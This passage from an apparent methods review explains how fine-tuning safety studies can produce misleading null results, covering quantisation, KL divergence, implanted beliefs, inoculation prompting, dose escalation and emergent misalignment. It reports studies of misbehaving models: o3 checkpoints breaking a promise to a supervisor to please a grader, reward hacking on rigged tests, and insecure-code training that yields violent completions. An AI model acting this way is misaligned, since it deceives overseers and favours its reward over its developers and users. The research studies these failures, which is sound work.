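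Their explanation is that unlearning moves the weights so little that the old and new values round to the same 4-bit number. In their example, the largest weight in a block is 200, so the 4-bit values are 25 apart and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning changes a weight from 3 to 5, both values round to zero. The 8-bit values are about 1.6 apart, so 3 becomes 3.1, 5 becomes 4.7, and the two values remain different. Unlearning is especially vulnerable to this problem because researchers use low learning rates, typically 10⁻⁵ or less, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. The one method that left no trace of the knowledge even at 4 bits also cut the model's score to zero on the material it was supposed to retain.

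Later work supports this explanation. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained LoRA adapters at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and above and merged them into the weights before quantising. The larger changes survived quantisation much better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the failure partly to the unlearned model sitting at a point where a small disturbance in certain directions brings the knowledge back.

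The same thing could happen in a safety study that fine-tunes a model at full precision and then tests a 4-bit version to save money. Quantisation might reverse a real drop in refusals before the test begins. A mismatch can also exaggerate an effect. *Mostly Reading* trained adapters on a 4-bit model but first tested them merged into a bfloat16 one. When it tested them on the 4-bit model instead, one of the measured gains shrank by 0.059 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

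| Fault | How the training log looks | Comparison that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter missing or only partly loaded | Normal | Loss on a few training examples, in the evaluation program and at the end of training |
| Answers masked | Loss is zero or undefined | The words that count toward the loss, printed for one batch, against the intended answer |
| Warm-up longer than the run | Loss falls only slightly | Learning rate added up over the run, against the same number of steps at the full rate |
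| Updates lost to rounding | Loss falls, often less than it should | A short run with a float32 copy against one without |
| Change removed by quantisation | Normal | Tuned and starting models, both at the precision of the safety test |

### Weights, probabilities and activations

If the run passes these checks, the researcher can ask how far the model moved. The most direct measure is the relative weight change:

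‖W_tuned − W_start‖ / ‖W_start‖

The double bars stand for the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a typical weight is 0.02 and training changes it by 0.0002, the relative change is 1%. For LoRA, the numerator is the norm of BA multiplied by the library's scaling factor.

The relative change in a model's weights takes little compute to measure, since it needs no prompts, but it is hard to interpret. Shiromani compared the stages that developers use to build chat models. Training on example answers moved the weights of the Olmo-3 model by about 15%. DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved the weights of several models by only 0.01–0.1% but still changed their behaviour sharply. Shiromani also compared each update's effect on the models' outputs with that of a random weight change of the same size. Training on example answers had about five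 times the effect of the random change, and DPO had between roughly 400 and 23,000 times the effect. A relative weight change of 0.1% could therefore have a substantial effect or almost none, depending on what produced it.

KL divergence measures the change in the outputs directly. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the tuned model's probability for a token and q is the starting model's, the divergence at that point is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

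Suppose that on some harmful request the starting model has a 0.98 chance of opening with a refusing token such as "Sorry", and that fine-tuning lowers it to 0.95. If we group all tokens into refusing and non-refusing ones, the divergence is:

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.98) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ −0.030 + 0.046 ≈ 0.016 nats

Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.012 nats instead, so researchers should report which order they used. Both numbers look tiny, even though the chance of not opening with a refusal has risen from 2% to 5%. Averaging over a whole reply makes the change look even smaller. If the other 199 tokens of a 200-token reply don't change, the average is 0.00008 nats per token.

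A large divergence can be just as misleading, because the model may have changed only its wording. For example, the starting model might open its refusals with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 8% of the time, and fine-tuning might change these to 10% and 88%. The total chance of a refusal is 0.98 in both models, but the divergence is about 1.9 nats, more than a hundred times as large as in the other example.

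Computers also introduce small numerical errors, so a very small divergence may reflect only those errors. Shiromani found that divergence estimates in float32 stopped shrinking at about 3×10⁻⁸ nats per token, however small the change to the weights. This minimum will be higher with less precise number formats. A researcher can measure it by running the starting model twice with different batch sizes and computing the divergence between the two runs.

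The other common distance uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researcher runs both models on the same text and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. Averaging these differences over many texts removes much of the variation between texts and leaves whatever change fine-tuning made across all of them. Like KL divergence, this distance depends on which texts the researcher uses.

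### Which prompts to use

Divergence on the training prompts is the best test of whether the run changed the model, because training should change its answers most there. If this divergence is close to zero, either the run failed or the data contained almost nothing new, as when Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers. Divergence on ordinary prompts, such as requests for recipes or travel advice, shows how far the change spread beyond the training task.

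Safety prompts are closest to the outcome of interest, but a small divergence on them does not mean that the training was weak. If the divergence is large on maths problems and close to zero on harmful requests, the training took effect but left the model's answers to those requests almost unchanged, which supports a null result on safety. If the divergence on safety prompts is large but the refusal rate is the same, the model may have reworded its refusals, or the judge may be missing a real change, so someone should read the replies.

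The result also depends on the text that follows each prompt. For harmful requests, this text could be the starting model's refusals, the tuned model's replies or a fixed harmful answer, and the two models may agree closely on one of these but not on another. Averaging easily hides a change in the opening words, so it makes sense to report the first few tokens separately.

### What distance predicts

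The strongest evidence for using KL divergence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. They trained some on example answers and others by reinforcement learning, then tested them on six general benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. The divergence between the starting and tuned models on the new task's prompts accounted for much of the variation in forgetting across both methods (R² = 0.71, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

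They also tried other distances on a small image-recognition network, which they could train to completion many times:

| Distance from the starting network | R² for predicting forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting network first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, tuned network first | 0.93 |
| Weight change, three versions | 0.34–0.58 |
| Activation change, two versions | 0.52–0.55 |

This is useful because measuring the divergence requires only the new task's prompts, which every fine-tuning study already has. But the relationship may be weaker than Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27) between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. It also reports that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shenfeld and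 colleagues fitted a curve and *Retaining by Doing* estimated the divergence from only 100 examples.

None of the six benchmarks that Shenfeld and colleagues used measures refusals, either. Divergence on the training prompts is probably the closest equivalent in fine-tuning to the amount of a drug in the blood, and it describes dose better than the learning rate does. But researchers have no estimate of how much divergence it takes to weaken refusals, and the amount probably varies across models and datasets.

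Activations are better at revealing what a model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the activation differences over the first five tokens. When they converted these differences into words, the results for the model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also gave the results to an AI agent to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent got at least the general idea for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

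A trace of this kind would be good evidence that narrow fine-tuning took effect, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the fine-tuning failed. Minder and colleagues found few or no readable traces after broad chat training, which clearly does change a model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also shrank the traces. When half the data was unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, although two of the three models tested had lost comparatively little of their belief in the false facts. Researchers often mix in ordinary data to make an experiment more realistic, so this check could fail in the studies designed to be most realistic.

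### Direction as well as size

Two models can move the same distance from their starting points and still differ greatly in what they refuse. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in weight space. The first, which they call the alignment direction, runs from a model before safety training to the finished chat model. The second is the direction in which fine-tuning on harmful data moves the chat model. They shifted the weights of three chat models along each direction and measured how far each model could move before its safety broke down. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the other (0.1287 against 0.0099 on their scale). The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2.

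Yang and colleagues then protected a model during training by penalising any movement at right angles to the alignment direction. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, 4.0% of outputs were harmful with the penalty and 17.6% without it. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not help.

Direction may not explain the whole difference. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so the successful penalty may also have made the model move less overall. The model learned to sort news articles by topic equally well with and without the penalty (84.3%), which counts against this simpler explanation, though the task may not require much movement. The experiment with shifted weights gives clearer evidence because it compares distances directly.

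Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured how far harmless training moved a model in a dangerous direction. They found this direction by fine-tuning on harmful data, and checked that pushing a model along it made the model less safe. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Early in training, the model moved quickly from 0 to 6 along the direction, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1.

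A researcher who stopped at the end of the early phase would have seen only a modest decline in safety, although the model had already covered most of the distance to the collapse. So even measuring movement in the right direction may give little warning of how close a model is to losing its refusals. Wang and colleagues compare the collapse to leaving a basin, within which a model can move without much effect on its safety. The size of the basin presumably varies between models, and researchers can't tell where its edge is from the distance travelled.

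A small distance is more conclusive than a large one. If the divergence on the training prompts is no larger than numerical error, the run had no measurable effect and the researcher should disregard its null result. A clearly larger divergence shows that the model moved, which rules out a missing adapter or a learning rate stuck at zero. It doesn't show that the model moved far enough, or in a direction, that would put its refusals at risk. It also doesn't show that the model learned its task, since a model can move a long way by getting worse at it.

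## Checking that the model learned what it was trained on

Researchers can check whether a model learned its task by measuring its loss on the training examples, its loss and accuracy on examples kept out of training, and the trained behaviour in situations unlike the training data. The checks later in this list take more work but rule out more mistakes.

### From the training loss to new situations

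The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A fall from 1.9 to 0.4 means the typical probability rose from about 15% to 67%. Every training program prints the loss, so it is easy to check, but a low training loss may only reflect memorisation. A model that sees the same 1,000 maths problems five times can learn to reproduce their answers without getting better at other problems.

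Measuring the loss on held-out problems guards against mistaking memorisation for learning, as long as the training data contains no copies of them. But the loss is averaged over every token of an answer, and most of those tokens are ordinary wording. Vishnubhotla and colleagues counted an average of 288 tokens per answer in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Suppose that 270 of these are wording and 18 are numbers the model has to work out. If training halves the loss on the wording from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the loss on the numbers at 0.8, the average falls from 0.61 to 0.33, even though the model has learned only how the answers are worded and no maths.

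Held-out accuracy avoids this problem by scoring only the final answer. It works best when the starting model does badly at the task, because a model that is already good has little room to improve. For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 86% of the school science questions in the ARC dataset before fine-tuning and 91% afterwards. That run changed the model's replies so much that it no longer answered safety questions in sentences, although the five-point gain alone would suggest that training had changed the model only slightly.

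A large gain can also be misleading, because the model may have learned the answer format rather than the skill. On Science10k, a set of harder science questions, Qwen3-8B went from 24% to 78%. Its starting score is about the same as guessing among four options, which is odd for a model that did so well on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a program that extracts answers by matching a fixed pattern, and they warn that small differences in format may have made some models look less accurate than they were. Part of the 54-point gain may therefore come from learning to end a reply in the right form. A researcher can estimate how much by showing the starting model a few correctly formatted answers in the prompt and scoring it again.

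A gain in skill may appear only when the prompt resembles the training data. Safety prompts usually don't, and they may come with a different system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). If the new behaviour depends on the system prompt used in training, the safety test will in effect examine something close to the starting model. Asking some of the maths problems with the safety test's exact system prompt and chat format can reveal this problem. If the gain still appears, the model has learned its task in that setting, though a model can learn its task well before its safety changes.

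### Choosing the settings by accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five harmless datasets to see what difference it makes to choose training settings by task accuracy, as a practitioner would. Four of them have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, ARC, Science10k and BoolQ, which contains true-or-false questions about short passages. The fifth, Alpaca, contains general instructions with no single right answer.

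The researchers tried four LoRA settings for each model and dataset. The adapter had rank 16 or 64 and was attached either to two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers or to all of its linear layers. This made 80 runs, each lasting five epochs at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁴. They tested the model after each epoch, for a total of 400 checkpoints (saved versions of a model). They gave each checkpoint 1,840 unsafe requests from four sources and classified the replies with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text.

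Accuracy rose throughout training for nearly all the models and tasks, so the most accurate checkpoint usually came from the last epoch. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then less common, ending near the starting level in the two 8B models. A study that stopped after one epoch could therefore report a rise in harmful answers that is mostly absent from the checkpoint a practitioner would release.

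They also used accuracy to examine SafeLoRA, which alters an adapter after training to protect the model's safety. SafeLoRA uses the same alignment direction as Yang and colleagues, from the model before safety training to the finished chat model. For each layer, it projects the adapter's update onto that direction, keeping only the part that lies along it. It then replaces the original update with the projected one, unless the two are similar. This requires no data or further training, but it may discard part of what the adapter learned.

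The results for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K show why accuracy matters:

| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers | Share of plain LoRA's gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9% | 5.1% | – |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5% | 6.9% | 100% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% | 17% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% | 97% |

The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint solves only about 50 more of the 1,319 test problems than the starting model, while plain LoRA solves about 297 more. A gain of 50 problems is roughly two standard errors, so we can't be very confident that this checkpoint learned any maths. Its low rate of harmful answers is therefore weak evidence that SafeLoRA protects a model that has learned its task. Someone who measured only harmful answers would miss this problem, choose this checkpoint, and report that SafeLoRA cut harmful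 answers from 6.9% to 2.5%.

The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint is much better evidence for the method than the safest one. It solves about nine fewer problems than plain LoRA and gives less than half as many harmful answers. The comparison is also fairer, because both checkpoints were chosen for accuracy. The safest checkpoint had the lowest rate of harmful answers among all the SafeLoRA runs on that dataset, so part of its advantage over a LoRA checkpoint chosen for accuracy may be luck.

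The same comparison gives mixed results elsewhere. With accuracy as the criterion for both methods, SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful answers than plain LoRA on GSM8K in all four models, and it was also more accurate in the two Qwen models. On Science10k, both 8B models were less accurate with SafeLoRA than with plain LoRA and gave more harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.7% to 9.7% in Qwen3-8B. SafeLoRA may well protect some models on some tasks, but these results don't support the claim that it does so in general.

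### Replies of a single letter

The study's largest increases in harmful answers were probably not real. After training on ARC, where the correct answer is always one letter, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 6.8% to 35.8%. The models gave single-letter replies to safety questions, and Llama Guard mistook many of these for unsafe answers, which probably explains both increases. Llama Guard was built to judge sentences, and its training data probably contained nothing like a lone letter after a question about a crime.

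The opposite error is also possible. For some comparisons, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a second judge to decide whether a reply fulfils the request. Its instructions count any reply that doesn't help with the request as non-compliant, which would include a single letter. A model that can no longer write a sentence would therefore look perfectly safe on that measure, and a study could report that refusals survived training when the model had stopped both refusing and complying.

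Task accuracy doesn't reveal this, since both Qwen models improved on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the replies alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model (they used GPT-2, an older one), and it is high for text that doesn't read like ordinary writing. They also suggest making the safety questions multiple-choice for models that have learned to answer only in that form. This would test the model in the format its users will see, but the scores would not be comparable with those of models tested on open questions.

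### Training meant to implant a belief

Some studies fine-tune a model to believe a claim and then test whether its honesty changes. Here "believe" means only that the model's answers and actions fit the claim. Task accuracy can't show whether the fine-tuning worked, because the training documents contain no questions and a model can repeat a claim without acting on it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three tests of how deep an implanted belief goes:

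- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and the belief should affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives a challenge. They told the model that its fine-tuning had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns.
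- **Internal representation:** whether the claim resembles true statements inside the model. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods of doing so. The first was a system prompt asserting the claim, the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second was AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on articles, textbook passages and other texts that a language model wrote as if the claim were true. For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

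The belief instilled by the system prompt generalised well, but the model often abandoned it when challenged, and its internal representation differed from that of real knowledge. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three tests. Beliefs instilled with synthetic documents often passed all three, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would have misled a researcher, the first by suggesting that the belief was secure and the second by suggesting that the training had failed.

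*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned models to treat a fact in the prompt as a belief. The training data were synthetic documents, each preceded by the fact it assumed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs did not withstand repeated push-back. An honesty test built on a long argument would therefore need a sturdier belief than one made up of single questions.

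*Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) describes models that learned the opposite of what their training text said. Asking the model a few direct questions about the claim would reveal this, but a falling loss or a large distance from the starting model would not, because both can look normal whichever way the belief changed.

Direct questions are not enough, however, if the safety test requires the model to act on the belief. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe models that recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it in their reasoning and actions on a task. Højmark and Scheurer got better results by writing documents closer in subject to the task. For a task about a particular programming language, for example, the documents would discuss rules for that language. They also dropped two measures that had kept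 the fact from surfacing in unrelated conversations, the ordinary web pages in the training data and the marker that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each document. For the same total amount of text, three passes over fewer documents often changed behaviour more than one pass over many.

They recommend checking a belief at several points in training to see whether it is still growing stronger. If it is, a null result at the end may only mean that training stopped too soon.

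### Verifying beliefs about graders and users

All of these difficulties arise in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model do whatever its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the program that scores a model's outputs during training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other on documents with those preferences reversed. The two copies will behave differently if the model follows the grader. If they behave alike, the grader's preferences may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may not have learned the preferences described in the documents.

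They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint's gap of 78 points is hard to explain unless the model believed the documents and acted on that belief. The early checkpoint's gap of 16 points is harder to interpret, because that checkpoint might have absorbed the documents less well.

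When Højmark and colleagues asked which authority preferred a given coding style, all four o3 checkpoints answered correctly about the grader almost every time. Both sets of honesty documents also clearly affected the early checkpoint's behaviour, cutting its promise-breaking well below the previous rate, perhaps by making honesty more prominent in general. But the late checkpoint mentioned the implanted information more often while working on ten further coding tasks. Among the longest fifth of the reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer), about 11% mentioned it at the late checkpoint and 1% at the early one. The early checkpoint could report the grader's preference when asked but seldom mentioned it during the tasks, which could mean that it gave the grader less weight or that the tasks did not prompt it to recall the belief.

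Other models gave wrong answers even to direct questions. Højmark and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave it documents in which European Union law requires one way of building a list in code and the leadership prefers another. When they asked what EU law requires, the model answered correctly only 27% of the time.

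To find out why, they repeated the test and sorted 312 answers by type. This time 31% were correct. The model swapped the two preferences in another 33%. In 18%, it recalled both correctly, reasoned about what the leadership would want, and answered with the leadership's preference. They also trained the model again on the EU documents alone, and recall rose to 100%. Recall in two similar cases rose from 53% to 100% and from 71% to 99%.

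Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the beliefs and that their loyalties distorted the answers. The answers in which the models recalled both preferences support this. The retraining is weaker evidence. As a positive control, it shows only that a model can learn the belief from the documents when nothing competes with them. It does not show that the models learned the belief in the original run, where a third of the answers reversed the preferences.

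They also looked for signs that the models had recognised the beliefs as planted. Automatic graders scanned about 80,000 replies, and people read the ones that looked most suspicious, finding one in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down, so it does not rule out unstated disbelief.

Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training settings many times to get reliable results. They acknowledge that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not follow its grader or that the set-up was poor. Their method is therefore much better at showing that a model follows its grader than at ruling this out.

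### Suppressing one trait while teaching another

Other studies test ways to stop a model from learning a harmful trait from its training data, and the desired null result is that the trait does not appear. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a learning rate of zero would achieve this perfectly, because the model would learn nothing. A method should count as successful only if the model still learned the good part of the data.

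The best-known method is inoculation prompting. Two separate papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced it in October 2025, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. During training, researchers instruct the model to show the bad trait, for instance with a prompt stating that cheating on the tests is acceptable here. They then remove the prompt and find that the trait is weaker than after ordinary training.

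The usual explanation is that a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well. For each correct token, a training step pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the prompt raises p from 0.20 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.80 to 0.05. Ideally this happens only for tokens that express the bad trait. But a prompt that asks for exactly what the data contain raises the probability of nearly every token, so the model learns almost nothing. A researcher can detect this from the training loss, which will be low from the first step and hardly fall.

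Riché and colleagues built nine set-ups whose training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment. They trained one reference model on the harmful data with no protection and another on a clean version, to show how strongly each trait appears when nothing interferes.

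Scoring both the wanted and the bad trait affects how a method based on KL divergence, which penalises any change in the model's replies to ordinary prompts, compares with the others. The method looks effective in studies where the wanted trait is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice, because it blocks nearly everything except that trait. When the model also had to carry the wanted trait into new situations, the method came last among the four existing ones tested. The study's own method, which supplies the bad trait during training through a temporary adapter instead of a prompt, gave the best trade-offs on average, but the uncertainty was too wide for a firm ranking.

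A test can show that a method suppresses an unwanted trait only if ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model that trait. In another set-up, the data were French answers in a cipher, and the unwanted trait was writing coherent text in that cipher. After ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the quality score of the deciphered French was close to zero. It reached about 0.05 with 15,000 examples and passed 0.20 with 50,000. At 5,000 examples, any method would have seemed to prevent the model from learning the cipher.

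### When the prompt changes between training and testing

Inoculation prompting adds a further complication because the model is tested without the prompt it was trained with. The model may have learned the bad trait fully but show it only when something like the training prompt is present. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be part of how the method works, and Riché and colleagues found direct evidence for it. After inoculation, they could bring the trait back with prompts that shared keywords with the training prompt, copied its structure, or even told the model not to show the trait. A test with an ordinary prompt would have missed the trait in those models.

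The wanted trait can come to depend on the training prompt in the same way. A simple mathematical model by Wichers and colleagues predicts that if behaviour learned under one prompt transfers only weakly to another, the wanted trait will hardly appear without the training prompt. Tan and colleagues found a related side effect in models trained to answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Inoculating against Spanish also changed how strongly the models learned to write in capitals, which the researchers could not explain.

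To separate these effects, a researcher can train another model with a fixed prompt unrelated to either trait, such as a sentence about Venus. If removing that prompt also weakens the unwanted trait, the change of prompt accounts for part of the result. Irrelevant prompts have had this effect in several set-ups, though in one that taught Spanish and capital letters they strengthened both traits instead. A researcher can also rephrase the inoculation prompt thousands of ways during training, so that the model can't tie its behaviour to one wording. This often restores the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted trait returns too.

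Ordinary fine-tuning studies run the same risk. If every training example begins with one system prompt and the safety test uses a different one, a lower score on the trained skill under the test prompt would show that part of the training did not carry over.

### A belief that did not shape later training

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether implanting beliefs through documents could replace an inoculation prompt and protect a model against later training that its developers don't control. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which rewarded cheating.

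Tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues showed that the model had learned the belief. It expressed the belief far more often than the original model did, used it in related tasks and defended it in debate. The later training also worked, and by the end the models that learned to cheat were doing so nearly 100% of the time. Yet the documents did not reduce misalignment. Models trained on them scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without them.

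Jose and Stastny also ran two controls. In the first, an ordinary inoculation prompt in the same set-up kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat, so misalignment could be prevented and the tests could detect this. The second tested whether documents can affect later training at all. They wrote about 19,000 more documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. After learning to cheat, the model trained on these documents gave clearly more consequentialist answers to moral questions, although learning to cheat did not have that effect on the original model.

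A broken set-up is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. If so, the tests of belief depth measure what a model says and does now, but don't establish that the belief will influence what it learns next. The result comes from one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA training on about 200 million tokens, while the original training of such models uses hundreds of billions or more. Jose and Stastny accept that training on more tokens, or full fine-tuning, might have worked.

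## Raising the dose until something changes

Jose and Stastny could not rule out that more training would have changed their result, and the same doubt applies to most null results after fine-tuning. A researcher can often settle it by raising the dose of training. If the model still refuses after one run, the researcher increases the learning rate or the number of steps and trains again, repeating this until something changes.

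### The procedure and its stopping points

The first run uses settings that an ordinary user would choose. At several checkpoints, the researcher measures the safety outcome, held-out accuracy on the training task, and general ability (for instance with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects). Later runs might triple the learning rate or double the number of steps. Changing one setting at a time helps, because a few large steps and many small ones don't always have the same effect. If the data are harmful, the researcher should also give a second copy of the model the same doses of a harmless version of the data, to see how much damage the training does regardless of content.

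Adding steps to a run usually raises the learning rate during the first epoch too, because most programs lower the rate towards zero over the planned length of the run. If the rate falls in a straight line, it averages 50% of its starting value over a one-epoch run but 83% over the first epoch of a three-epoch run, so the longer run gives a stronger dose from the beginning. When *BLOCK-EM* extended training beyond one epoch, it replaced a rate that fell from 7.5×10⁻⁵ to zero with a constant 3.75×10⁻⁵, the average of the falling rate. This kept the dose in the first epoch roughly the same as before.

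The researcher can stop at any of three points, and each supports a different conclusion:

| Stopping point | What the researcher may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The safety outcome moves | This training can change the behaviour, and the test can detect it | Whether the content of the data caused the change, unless the harmless version left safety alone |
| The training task stops improving and safety is unchanged | A user who stops once the model has learned the task will probably not see a change | What further training would do |
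| General ability breaks and safety was unchanged until then | No dose of this recipe that leaves a usable model has a detectable effect | Other data, other kinds of fine-tuning, and changes too small for the test |

If refusals fall only at three times the usual learning rate, the null result at the usual rate is still true, but it no longer supports the claim that refusals resist this kind of training. The last row corresponds to the toxicologists' top dose and gives the strongest null result a single recipe can provide.

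Many published runs reach none of these points. If a run ends with refusals unchanged, general ability intact and maths accuracy still climbing, it shows only that refusals did not change after that number of steps at that learning rate. This may be useful if customers train at exactly that dose, but it is weak evidence about a customer who trains for twice as long.

A null result can be most misleading at the second stopping point, which is tempting because practitioners tend to stop there too.

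### Misalignment that came after the task

The best evidence on this comes from Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding requests answered with insecure code. Each run used LoRA and lasted one epoch, or 43 steps of up to 128 examples. They also trained a copy of each model on secure code.

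Schreiber and Goldstein tested for emergent misalignment by having each model complete 240 sentence openings three times. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the copy trained on secure code, to exclude damage that training on any code would cause.

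Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned on both random seeds, and three others were misaligned on one. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint at which the two copies did not differ significantly, and measured how much of the training task the model had learned by then. The task score was the insecurity of the model's code on held-out requests, as a share of the total change over the run.

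| Model | Seed | Last step without detectable misalignment | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5% |

In the first of these runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the task skill at step 8, and its alignment score was about the same as the secure copy's. The score then dropped sharply and ended the run 3.06 points below the secure copy's. At step 8, the model would have passed a manipulation check based on held-out task performance, before most of the misalignment appeared.

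Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model, so they could not look at earlier checkpoints and instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, but the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure copies shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56.

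### Good advice for developers, bad news for null results

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable. A developer can save checkpoints, test each one, and release the last one that is still aligned, losing on average only 7% of the task skill. If the service doesn't provide checkpoints, a lower learning rate gives much of the same benefit. This is sensible advice for someone who wants a specialised model and can run the tests.

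The same results show how a researcher testing whether insecure code misaligns DeepSeek-V3.1 could get a misleading null result. Eight steps cover 1,024 examples, an ordinary size for a fine-tuning dataset. A researcher who trained for one epoch on that many examples would have found that the model learned to write insecure code but stayed aligned, and would have reported no effect on alignment. In a run planned for eight steps, the learning rate would usually also fall during training, which would weaken the dose further. Likewise, GPT-4o trained at the reduced rate would have shown only about a quarter of the full effect, which a small test could easily miss.

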